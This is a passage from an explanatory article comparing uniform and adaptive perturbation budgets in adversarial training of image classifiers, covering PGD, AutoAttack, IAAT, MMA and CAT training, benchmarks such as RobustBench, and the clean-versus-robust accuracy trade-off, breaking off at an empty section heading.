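# Uniform and adaptive perturbation budgets in adversarial training, and what a uniform budget costs in accuracy

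## Adversarial training and the perturbation budget

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm perturbs each example to raise the model's error on it, and the model learns from the perturbed version. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), caps the size of that change. Most work on images uses a uniform budget, the same ε for every training example. The resulting models resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Some researchers attribute part of this loss of accuracy to the uniform budget, arguing that some examples need smaller budgets. They propose adaptive budgets, in which each example, class or user has its own ε.

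### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies, though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. If a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c, a second image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier puts z in a different class, z lies within distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

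The definition assumes that c is still the right answer for z, which is safe only when ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

Distance here nearly always means the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. The points within ε of x form a norm ball, which for this norm is shaped like a cube. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the figures below, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can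 end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once.

Budget sizes in different norms are not directly comparable. The Euclidean (ℓ2) norm measures the total length of the change, so a perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

The 8/255 budget is a convention. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use it for five of their six image datasets. For the sixth, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells, they use 3/255 because they worry that a larger change might alter the true label. Within each dataset, every image still has the same budget.

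### The min-max objective

The idea of training on adversarial examples dates from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues mixed them with clean ones, according to Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Mądry and colleagues later gave the method its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. They write it as an average over the data distribution. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write it as a sum over N training images, which is more convenient here:

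$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, x a training image, y its label, δ the perturbation, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the loss stays small even for the worst perturbation in the ball, no perturbation in the ball can fool the model on that image, but perturbations larger than ε still might.

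An adaptive budget changes one symbol:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Each image now has its own cap, ε_i. The budget is uniform if all the caps are equal, and training on an image whose cap is zero is ordinary training.

An adaptive method needs a rule from outside the training objective to set the ε_i. If the ε_i were chosen to minimize the training loss, they would all be zero, because shrinking a ball can never raise the worst loss inside it. The proposed rules differ a good deal. The training budget also doesn't limit an attacker at test time, when the images have no assigned ε_i. Robustness tests normally give the attack one ε for all images, however the model was trained.

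### One step of projected gradient descent

No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so in practice an algorithm approximates it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from a random point in the ball around x and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

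The sign of the gradient for each number in the image shows whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves each number by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any number outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose a red value of 100 starts at 105 after the random draw, and raising it would increase the loss. The first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the sign flips on the third step, the value drops to 106. After the seventh step, the training algorithm updates the model's parameters on the altered image and moves to the next batch.

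Switching from a uniform to an adaptive budget requires replacing ε with ε_i in the projection and the random start, and perhaps rescaling α.

PGD might miss the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient methods would do little better, though it does not rule out a rare point with much higher loss that none of them finds.

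Training with ten-step PGD takes more computing time than normal training. Teymourian and colleagues count eleven forward and eleven backward passes through the network per batch, compared with one of each for normal training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is appealing because it takes only a single step, of size ε. However, it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist only the one-step attack. One network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with FGSM had 85.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by FGSM and 0.06% on images perturbed by ten-step PGD.

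### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within a stated budget. As the FGSM example shows, a robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack. It is also only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

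Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten that bound. They had found two weaknesses in ordinary PGD as a test. Its fixed step size often leaves it stuck at a mediocre perturbation, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, can give it a poor search direction or none at all. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't tell which way to step. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

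AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides one gap between output scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The attack tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
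- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's outputs and makes 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so it still works where, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains, a defence has made the gradients uninformative.

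Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is smaller on sound defences. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues, a PGD-trained network had 50.60% accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 46.15% against AutoAttack. That difference still matters, because some of the improvements that researchers claim for new training methods are no larger.

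### What a larger uniform budget costs

Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training at 8/255. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate against twenty-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 experiments with a smaller network. Normal training gave 92.94% clean accuracy and 0% against AutoAttack at 8/255, while ten-step PGD training gave 79.37% and 46.15%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 73.89% to 53.57% and gave 22.88% accuracy against AutoAttack.

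TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the usual method for trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy. It trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. The weight on the penalty, commonly 6 on CIFAR-10, determines how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness at a fixed ε.

The other setting is the budget. Teymourian and colleagues trained models at four uniform budgets with N-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues designed this one-step method to avoid catastrophic overfitting by adding strong random noise before the gradient step. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results from Teymourian and colleagues with those de Jorge and colleagues published.

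| Training budget | Clean, Teymourian and colleagues | Ten-step PGD, Teymourian and colleagues | Clean, de Jorge and colleagues | AutoAttack, de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 88.36% | 66.06% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 80.36% | 44.36% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 71.03% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 62.86% | 19.0% |

Each extra 4/255 costs eight to ten points of clean accuracy in both sets of experiments.

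In the robust columns, the attack budget almost certainly grows with the training budget, so the scores do not show that a larger training budget makes a model weaker. Teymourian and colleagues do not state the attack budget beside these figures, but when they halved N-FGSM's gradient step and attacked at 8/255, the model kept only 39.84% against ten-step PGD. A model trained at 4/255 could hardly keep 66.44% against that same attack. The robust figures are also within two points of the PGD results of de Jorge and colleagues at each budget. The 29.23% in the last row is therefore best read as a score against a 16/255 attack, which is a much harder test than the one in the first row.

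N-FGSM is an imperfect way to measure how a budget affects accuracy, because its training perturbations can exceed ε. The method adds noise of up to 2ε per value, then a gradient step of ε, and never projects the result back, so a training image can end up as far as 3ε from the original. De Jorge and colleagues also tested GradAlign, which keeps its perturbations within ε and uses a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign's clean accuracy falls from 88.55% at 4/255 to 61.66% at 16/255, so the decline is not an artefact of the noise.

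A side experiment by Teymourian and colleagues gives some idea of how much robustness to a fixed-size attack is gained as clean accuracy falls. Their method, SORA, varies the size of its single training step up to a cap. They tried three caps on CIFAR-10 while keeping ε at 8/255. With the other settings at their defaults, raising the cap from 1.5ε to 2ε lowered clean accuracy from 83.97% to 79.84% and raised accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.70% to 48.70%. Raising it further to 2.5ε lowered clean accuracy by another four points and improved robustness by less than one point. A cap on the step is not quite a budget, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but in these results stronger training perturbations bring quickly diminishing returns. The experiment applied each cap to all images alike, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy loss is even across them.

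### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks above are evasion attacks, in which the attacker perturbs an input at test time to make the trained model fail. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead inserts false data into the training set to change what the model learns.

Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from the past behaviour of many users, are vulnerable to poisoning because almost anyone can open an account. A seller might create a few hundred fake profiles that praise one product alongside popular ones. After training on these profiles, the system starts to recommend the product to real customers, even though their own data is unaltered.

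Adversarial training can serve as a defence here too, but it usually perturbs the vectors of numbers that the system learns for each user and item instead of simulating the attack itself. The hope is that a model that tolerates small shifts in these vectors will also tolerate the shifts that fake profiles cause. The budget then limits the length of the change to a learned vector. These vectors have no fixed scale like the 0 to 255 of a pixel, so a budget of 8/255, for example, does not carry over to them.

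## The case for one budget for every example

The arguments for a uniform budget come mostly from work on how to test a defence, and they start with the attacker.

### The budget describes the attacker

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For image classifiers, the limit on what the attacker can do is usually the perturbation budget. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Mądry, a co-author, had already taken this view of the budget when he and colleagues introduced the set of allowed perturbations to formalise "the manipulative power of the adversary".

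On this view, ε describes what the attacker can do. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 8 levels can do so to any image, including one that had a budget of only 3 in training. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, so the attacker could look for the kinds of image that received small budgets in training.

Lowering ε_i for an easily attacked image therefore gives up some protection. The amount lost depends on how well robustness learned at a small budget transfers to a larger one, and the evidence suggests that it often transfers poorly. In CIFAR-10 experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that different defences all tend towards similarly low robustness once the test budget exceeds the training budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) draws the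 same conclusion from models trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

These experiments gave every image in a training set the same small budget. They are only indirect evidence about giving one image a small budget when others have large ones, because the network may learn from the other images. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) tested budgets that vary between images in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, using a method they call IAAT. On ImageNet, their adaptive ResNet-50 had 22.72% accuracy against 1,000-step PGD at 16/255, compared with 35.82% for uniform training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network's accuracy under attack was only about one point lower with adaptive training than with uniform training.

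### How a weak model excuses itself

Most adaptive methods use the model they are training to set each ε_i. IAAT stores a budget for each image and updates it every epoch (one pass through the training data). On CIFAR-10, it first attacks the image with PGD at 1.9 levels above the stored budget. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the higher value becomes the target. If not, IAAT attacks at the stored budget, and if the model classifies the image correctly, the stored budget is the target. Otherwise the target is 1.9 levels below the stored budget, and IAAT doesn't test that value. The stored budget then moves a tenth of the way to the target. If an image starts with a budget of 8 and the model fails both tests every epoch, the budget drops to 7.81 after one epoch and 6.1 after ten.

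A defender of the uniform budget would say that this rule lets a weak model excuse itself:

1. The model has not yet learned to resist attacks on some image, so PGD fools it at a budget of 8.
2. The rule treats this failure as a sign that 8 is too much for the image, and lowers the budget.
3. The model now trains on a weaker perturbation of the image, which demands less of it.
4. The decision boundary stays close to the image, PGD succeeds again, and the budget falls further.

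PGD can succeed at a budget of 8 because an image of another class lies that close, or because the model is bad. The adaptive rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. A uniform budget keeps training the model to resist perturbations of size 8 in both, which is futile if the classes overlap but right if the model is at fault.

Balaji and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. An untrained network guesses at random, which, they found, makes the budgets "shrink rapidly". Their remedy was to begin with a uniform budget, for five or ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for 30 of 110 epochs on ImageNet. On ImageNet they also stopped any budget from falling below 4/255, though they list this among their tricks for faster training. The effect of the uniform warmup is large on CIFAR-100, where they trained a wide network in three ways:

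| Training, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no warmup | 75.48% | 13.71% |
| Adaptive after a uniform warmup | 68.80% | 24.36% |
| Uniform throughout | 59.58% | 25.49% |

The uniform warmup probably helps because the adaptive rule needs a competent model to set each image's budget. It is less likely that the uniform phase supplies the robustness and the adaptive phase reduces it, since the warmup took only ten of the 110 epochs and the model that had it kept more than half of the gain in clean accuracy. The adaptive rule can also raise budgets, because an image that withstands its current budget soon gets a larger one. The average budget in Balaji and colleagues' experiments settled at around 11, above the usual 8.

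MMA training addresses the circularity objection better. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets each image's budget to its current margin, the distance to the model's decision boundary. Ding and colleagues approximate the margin by running PGD and then searching along the direction of the perturbation for the point where the model's prediction changes. They acknowledge that this makes the constraint depend on the model's parameters, unlike in standard adversarial training. But the method trains on the point at the boundary, and they prove that a gradient step of suitable size there increases the margin. A weak model starts with small budgets, which grow during training until they reach a preset maximum.

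Under MMA training and IAAT, the model still doesn't have to resist attacks on images that it gets wrong even without an attack. Both methods train on the clean versions of these images, so the budget is effectively zero.

Other rules have the same dependence. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) derives budgets from the model's loss on the clean image. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) attacks every image in a batch, ranks the images by the direction of the resulting perturbations, and gives the top half the full budget and the rest zero. Ranking prevents a general collapse because half of each batch always gets the full budget, but it also means that even an excellent model trains on the other half with no attack.

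### Comparing defences

Suppose one team's defence is 60% accurate within budgets the team chose, and another team's is 50% accurate within different budgets. These scores don't show which defence is better, and either team could raise its score by shrinking its budgets. A benchmark therefore can't let defenders choose their own budgets.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model at a fixed budget. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence that tend to defeat the standard attacks without being robust, such as classifiers that add randomness to their outputs. It is still the reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

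*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) also fixes the training budget, and none of the training methods in its main comparison gives each example its own budget. It tests 229 models on seven datasets against the usual attacks, and also measures how often a model stays correct under random perturbations, using 100 samples around each test image.

| Benchmark | Data | Training budget | Budget at test time |
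|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Not prescribed | 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) |
| RobustBench | ImageNet | Not prescribed | 4/255 (ℓ∞) |
| PRBench | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | Random changes up to 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 |
| PRBench | Six other image datasets | 8/255 | Random changes up to 8/255, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12 |

Fixing the training budget makes it easier to see what else affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with six kinds of adversarial training, all with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy ranged from 73.98% to 87.55%, and accuracy against AutoAttack from 44.77% to 49.05%. The budget was the same for all six, so it can't explain the spread of more than 13 points in clean accuracy. The methods differ in their loss functions and in how they generate perturbations.

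### A promise that others can check

A uniform budget also allows a simple guarantee that no change of up to 8 levels per pixel value will alter the model's answer. One counterexample refutes it, but Carlini and colleagues insist that the counterexample must stay inside the budget. If a defence claims to resist ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5, an attack that needs a longer one does not break it. Proving the guarantee is much harder. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy within a norm ball is intractable in general, even for some networks with one layer.

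With adaptive budgets, the guarantee would need an ε for each new image, and so a rule for setting it. If the rule sets ε to the largest perturbation the model can withstand on that image, the guarantee is empty, because every model would meet it.

Guarantees can still be sound when they differ from input to input. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the copies get the winning label, with p above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Each input gets its own certified distance, and no one has to choose a budget in advance.

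Averaging these distances into one score can rank a useless classifier above a much better one. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes. The first always gives the same answer, so it is wrong half the time. The second is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 200 noisy copies per input and σ = 1, the first has the higher average, 0.913 against 0.909. Counting the inputs each classifier protects at a fixed distance gives a more sensible result. At a distance of 0.5, the first protects half the inputs and the second protects nearly all of them.

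Sun and colleagues deliberately exploited the flaw. They dropped hard images from training, gave extra weight to easy ones, and reached a record average certified distance on CIFAR-10. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p rather than a single number. Their results concern certified distances, not adaptive training budgets, but researchers using adaptive budgets face a similar temptation to make a method look better by giving up on difficult examples.

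### What the fixed ball is for

Supporters of the fixed ball acknowledge its limits. Croce and colleagues say that they took their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. The figure of 8/255 does not come from measurements of real attackers. They call robustness within the ball "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes norm balls as "a toy game", valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

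*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the best solutions to the toy problem do not seem to generalise to other threat models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong", because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images it alters. This objection is fair if 8/255 is meant to represent real attackers, but weaker if the ball is used as a common standard of comparison.

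These admissions weaken the claim that the budget describes the attacker. If no one has measured the attacker, 8/255 describes a hypothetical one. However, the argument relies only on the premise that the attacker's limits do not depend on the defender's model, not on the exact number.

The stated purpose of the ball raises a more serious difficulty for a uniform budget. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers adopted norms as a proxy for visual similarity, since replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. But the size of change that turns one thing into another could well differ from picture to picture. The theory in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) already allows for this, because it defines the set of perturbations available to the attacker as a function of the input. Neither the threat-model argument nor the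 circularity objection would apply to a budget that depended on what people see in each picture, since both count only against budgets that depend on the model.

Defenders of the uniform budget must also grant that robust models are less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with normally trained ones. When the architectures matched exactly, the average gap in clean accuracy ranged from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a uniform budget from the other effects of adversarial training.

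### The training budget and the test budget

The case so far mixes the choice of which budget to train with and the choice of which to test with. The two are easy to confuse because the standard objective contains a single ε, which researchers often use for both. The arguments from the threat model, comparability and checkable guarantees all concern testing a finished model. Only the concession argument and the circularity objection apply to training.

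Even with uniform budgets, the best training budget can differ from the test budget. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained models with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels and tested them all at 8. Training at 4 gave the highest average robustness over three runs. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) found that a larger training budget lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and it recommends matching the training budget to the test budget when the test budget is known. The right choice seems to depend on the data and the training method.

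Researchers also vary the training budget over time. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) raises ε gradually from zero to its target, using the same value for all images at any moment. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) describes a similar schedule that settles at 8/255, "the conventional level".

The training procedure in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) comes closer to an adaptive budget. The budget for each image starts small and grows until the attack fools the model or the budget reaches a maximum, so easily attacked images get smaller perturbations. This is meant to avoid both a sharp drop in robustness just beyond a single ε and training on "impossible" examples.

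Requiring a uniform test budget is therefore consistent with leaving the training budget free. Adaptive training is then one more technique, like a new loss function, to be judged by its test results. RobustBench already does this. It tests a model from Ding and colleagues at the same ε as competing models, with a note that MMA training aims at "input-adaptive robustness". Under this rule, the concession argument becomes a prediction that adaptive training will lose robust accuracy at the full budget.

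Robustness can be tested at several values of ε while still giving every image the same budget in each test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents evidence that evaluation at a single budget is brittle, and favours curves that show robust accuracy at many budgets. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how comparisons between models change as the budget increases.

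## The case for fitting the budget to each image

Four points on a line can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of adaptive budgets. Points at −3 and −0.1 belong to class A, and points at 0.1 and 3 belong to class B. The classifier assigns every point below a single threshold to A and the rest to B. An attacker may move each point by up to 0.5.

No threshold protects all four points. The threshold must lie above 0.4 to keep −0.1 in class A after a move of 0.5 to the right, but at −0.4 or below to keep 0.1 in class B after an equal move to the left. Training with a uniform budget of 0.5 can therefore protect only one of the two near points. No threshold does better than 0.5, which misclassifies the point at 0.1 even without an attack but keeps the other three correctly classified under attack.

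Now suppose the near points have budgets of 0.09 and the far points have budgets of 2.9. A threshold of 0 satisfies all four budgets, and no threshold more than 0.01 from 0 does, so training settles there.

| Threshold | No attack | Attack of 0.5 | Attack of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform budget) | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 (adaptive budgets) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Adaptive budgets gain 25 points of clean accuracy and lose 25 points of robust accuracy against an attack of 0.5. Their robust accuracy is higher against an attack of 2.9, because a threshold of 0.5 lies closer to the far point in class B. The gain in clean accuracy comes entirely from the small budgets, because the budgets of 2.9 only require the threshold to be within 0.1 of zero, which the near points already guarantee.

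Supporters of adaptive budgets argue that no boundary can protect the near points at a budget of 0.5, so a uniform budget makes the boundary worse for nothing. This is only partly right, because the worse boundary does protect one of the two near points. The argument also assumes that photographs of different classes can be as close together, relative to the usual budget, as these points are, and that has to be tested by measurement.

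### Instance adaptive adversarial training

Balaji and colleagues designed IAAT around this reasoning. Ideally, each ε_i would be as large as possible without the ball reaching an image of another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so the algorithm estimates it with the rule described earlier, which raises, keeps or lowers each budget according to how the current model performs against PGD. On CIFAR-10, a budget moves by at most 0.19 levels per epoch, so one unusual attack result has little effect. Over the 195 epochs that follow the uniform warmup on the smaller network, the budget could still rise from 8 levels to about 45 for an image that the model classified correctly under every attack.

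The search takes extra computing time. An image may need one PGD run at the larger budget, another at the stored budget, and a third at the updated budget to produce the training perturbation. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues shortened the search attacks from 30 steps to 10 to save time.

On CIFAR-10, IAAT raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, from 83.20% to 87.26%, but its accuracy against 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On a wider network, clean accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% (90.67% in two other tables of the same paper), and accuracy under attack rose from 44.84% to 46.54%. IAAT also raised the ResNet-18's average accuracy on ordinary image corruptions, which were absent from training, from 73.73% to 78.82%. However, the wider network's accuracy against perturbations prepared on a separately trained copy of the model fell from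 62.77% to 58.20%.

A smaller uniform budget would also have raised clean accuracy, so comparing IAAT only with training at 8/255 doesn't show whether varying the budget between images helps. Balaji and colleagues therefore trained models at every uniform budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted their clean accuracy against their robust accuracy. On both CIFAR datasets, IAAT did better than the resulting curve, with and without its warmup. This is the paper's best evidence that varying the budget gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than a single smaller budget can.

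The ImageNet results lack this comparison. The only uniform baseline there used 16/255, four times the budget at which RobustBench tests ImageNet models.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform budget of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

IAAT is much more accurate than the uniform model against small perturbations and much less accurate against large ones. A uniform model trained at 4/255 or 8/255 might show a similar pattern, so IAAT's gain of nearly twelve points in clean accuracy can't be attributed to per-image budgets. The attacks were also easier to resist than usual because each one targeted a single randomly chosen wrong class, which may be why perturbations of 4/255 barely affect the uniform model.

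Other methods can make a similar trade. Balaji and colleagues also tried adversarial training with mixup, which trains on blends of images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 89.47% accuracy on clean images and 38.49% against 1,000-step PGD. IAAT without its warmup performed almost the same, at 89.62% and 38.08%. With the warmup, IAAT was more robust than mixup but had lower clean accuracy.

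### Stopping the attack at the boundary

IAAT moves its budgets gradually over many epochs. Other methods decide afresh, each time they attack an image, how far the perturbation should go.

In 2019, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* made an early case for fitting the budget to each image. It measures a perturbation by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, rather than by the change in each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the training attack starts with a budget of 0.01, equivalent to moving 1% of the image's brightness by one pixel. It raises the budget by 50% every five steps until the model misclassifies the image or the budget reaches about 0.38.

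The growing budget is meant to avoid a sharp drop in robustness beyond a single budget without training on "impossible" examples. The trained model had 76% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 3% for an ordinary model, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 80.69% compared with 94.70%. The paper reports no model trained at a fixed Wasserstein budget, so these results show that adversarial training works in this setting, but not that the growing budget helped.

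MMA training, which trains on the "shortest successful perturbation" of each image, rests on more theory. Ding and colleagues also use margins to explain uniform training, which raises either a lower bound or an upper bound on the margin, depending on the image. Only raising the lower bound guarantees a larger margin, so uniform training may leave some images no safer. This is a reason to fit the budget to the margin even for someone who cares only about robustness.

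Friendly adversarial training, introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), keeps the same ball for every image and limits the number of PGD steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the stopping rule as a formula:

$$t_i = \min\{\tau_i + K,\ T\}$$

Here τ_i is the first step at which the model misclassifies the image, K is the number of steps taken after that, and T is the maximum number of steps. With K = 2 and T = 10, an image that the model first misclassifies at the third step gets five steps, and an image that it never misclassifies gets all ten.

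Stopping early is meant to prevent what the 2020 paper calls the cross-over mixture problem, in which perturbed images from one class end up among the images of another. The attacks also become harder without a schedule, because the model takes more steps to fool as it improves. Unlike IAAT, the method saves computing time.

It is less clear that friendly training produces smaller perturbations. In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu measured the distance between each training image and its perturbed version, and found that friendly training, like standard training, placed the perturbed images on the surface of the ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, a single pixel value at its limit puts an image on the surface, even if the other 3,071 values have hardly changed, so the measurement doesn't rule out milder perturbations overall.

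### Softening the label as well

Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, argue that the label should change along with the budget. If an attack moves an image exactly to the boundary between two classes, a perfect model should give each class a probability of 50%. Standard adversarial training still demands 100% for the original class. Cheng and colleagues expect adaptive budgets to make this worse, since each budget distorts the loss in its own way. Their method, customized adversarial training, uses a softened label:

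$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

Here y_i is the original label, c is 10, and u is a random probability distribution over all the classes. At a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, 69% of the label's weight stays on the original class and the other 31% is distributed according to u.

Every budget starts at zero. Each time the algorithm reaches an image, it attacks with 0.005 (about 1.3 levels) more than the stored budget. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the algorithm stores the higher value, up to a cap of 8/255. If the attack succeeds, the 2020 version keeps the stored budget, while the version that Cheng and colleagues published in 2022 resets it to zero. Under the 2022 rule, if the model can classify an image correctly under attacks of up to 4 levels but not 5, the image's budget would rise to 1.3, 2.6 and 3.8 levels, then return to zero when the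 attack at 5.1 succeeded, and the cycle would repeat.

In both versions, the model trains on the perturbation that has just fooled it. This partly answers the objection that a weak model would face only easy attacks, because the attacks stay slightly beyond what it can handle. The method also needs no separate search, since the same attack tests the budget and supplies the training example.

An experiment with VGG-16, an older type of network, separates the two changes on CIFAR-10:

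| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform budget | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Uniform budget, softened labels | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Adaptive budgets, original labels | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| Adaptive budgets, softened labels | 84.22% | 75.54% |

Adaptive budgets alone add more than seven points of clean accuracy and about two points of robust accuracy, which supports using them. The jump to 75.54% in the last row is suspicious because the full method kept only 51.81% against the C&W attack, which uses the gap between the model's output scores. Cheng and colleagues observe that softened labels narrow this gap and tend to help more against PGD than against C&W. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from PGD being a weak attack on this kind of model.

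For a wider network, the paper's introduction reports 73% accuracy against PGD, 71% against C&W and 93.48% on clean images, but no single model achieved all three. In the 2020 results, the model with 93.48% clean accuracy had 61.88% against C&W, while the model with 71.67% against C&W had 89.61% clean accuracy.

### Using a second network to set the budget

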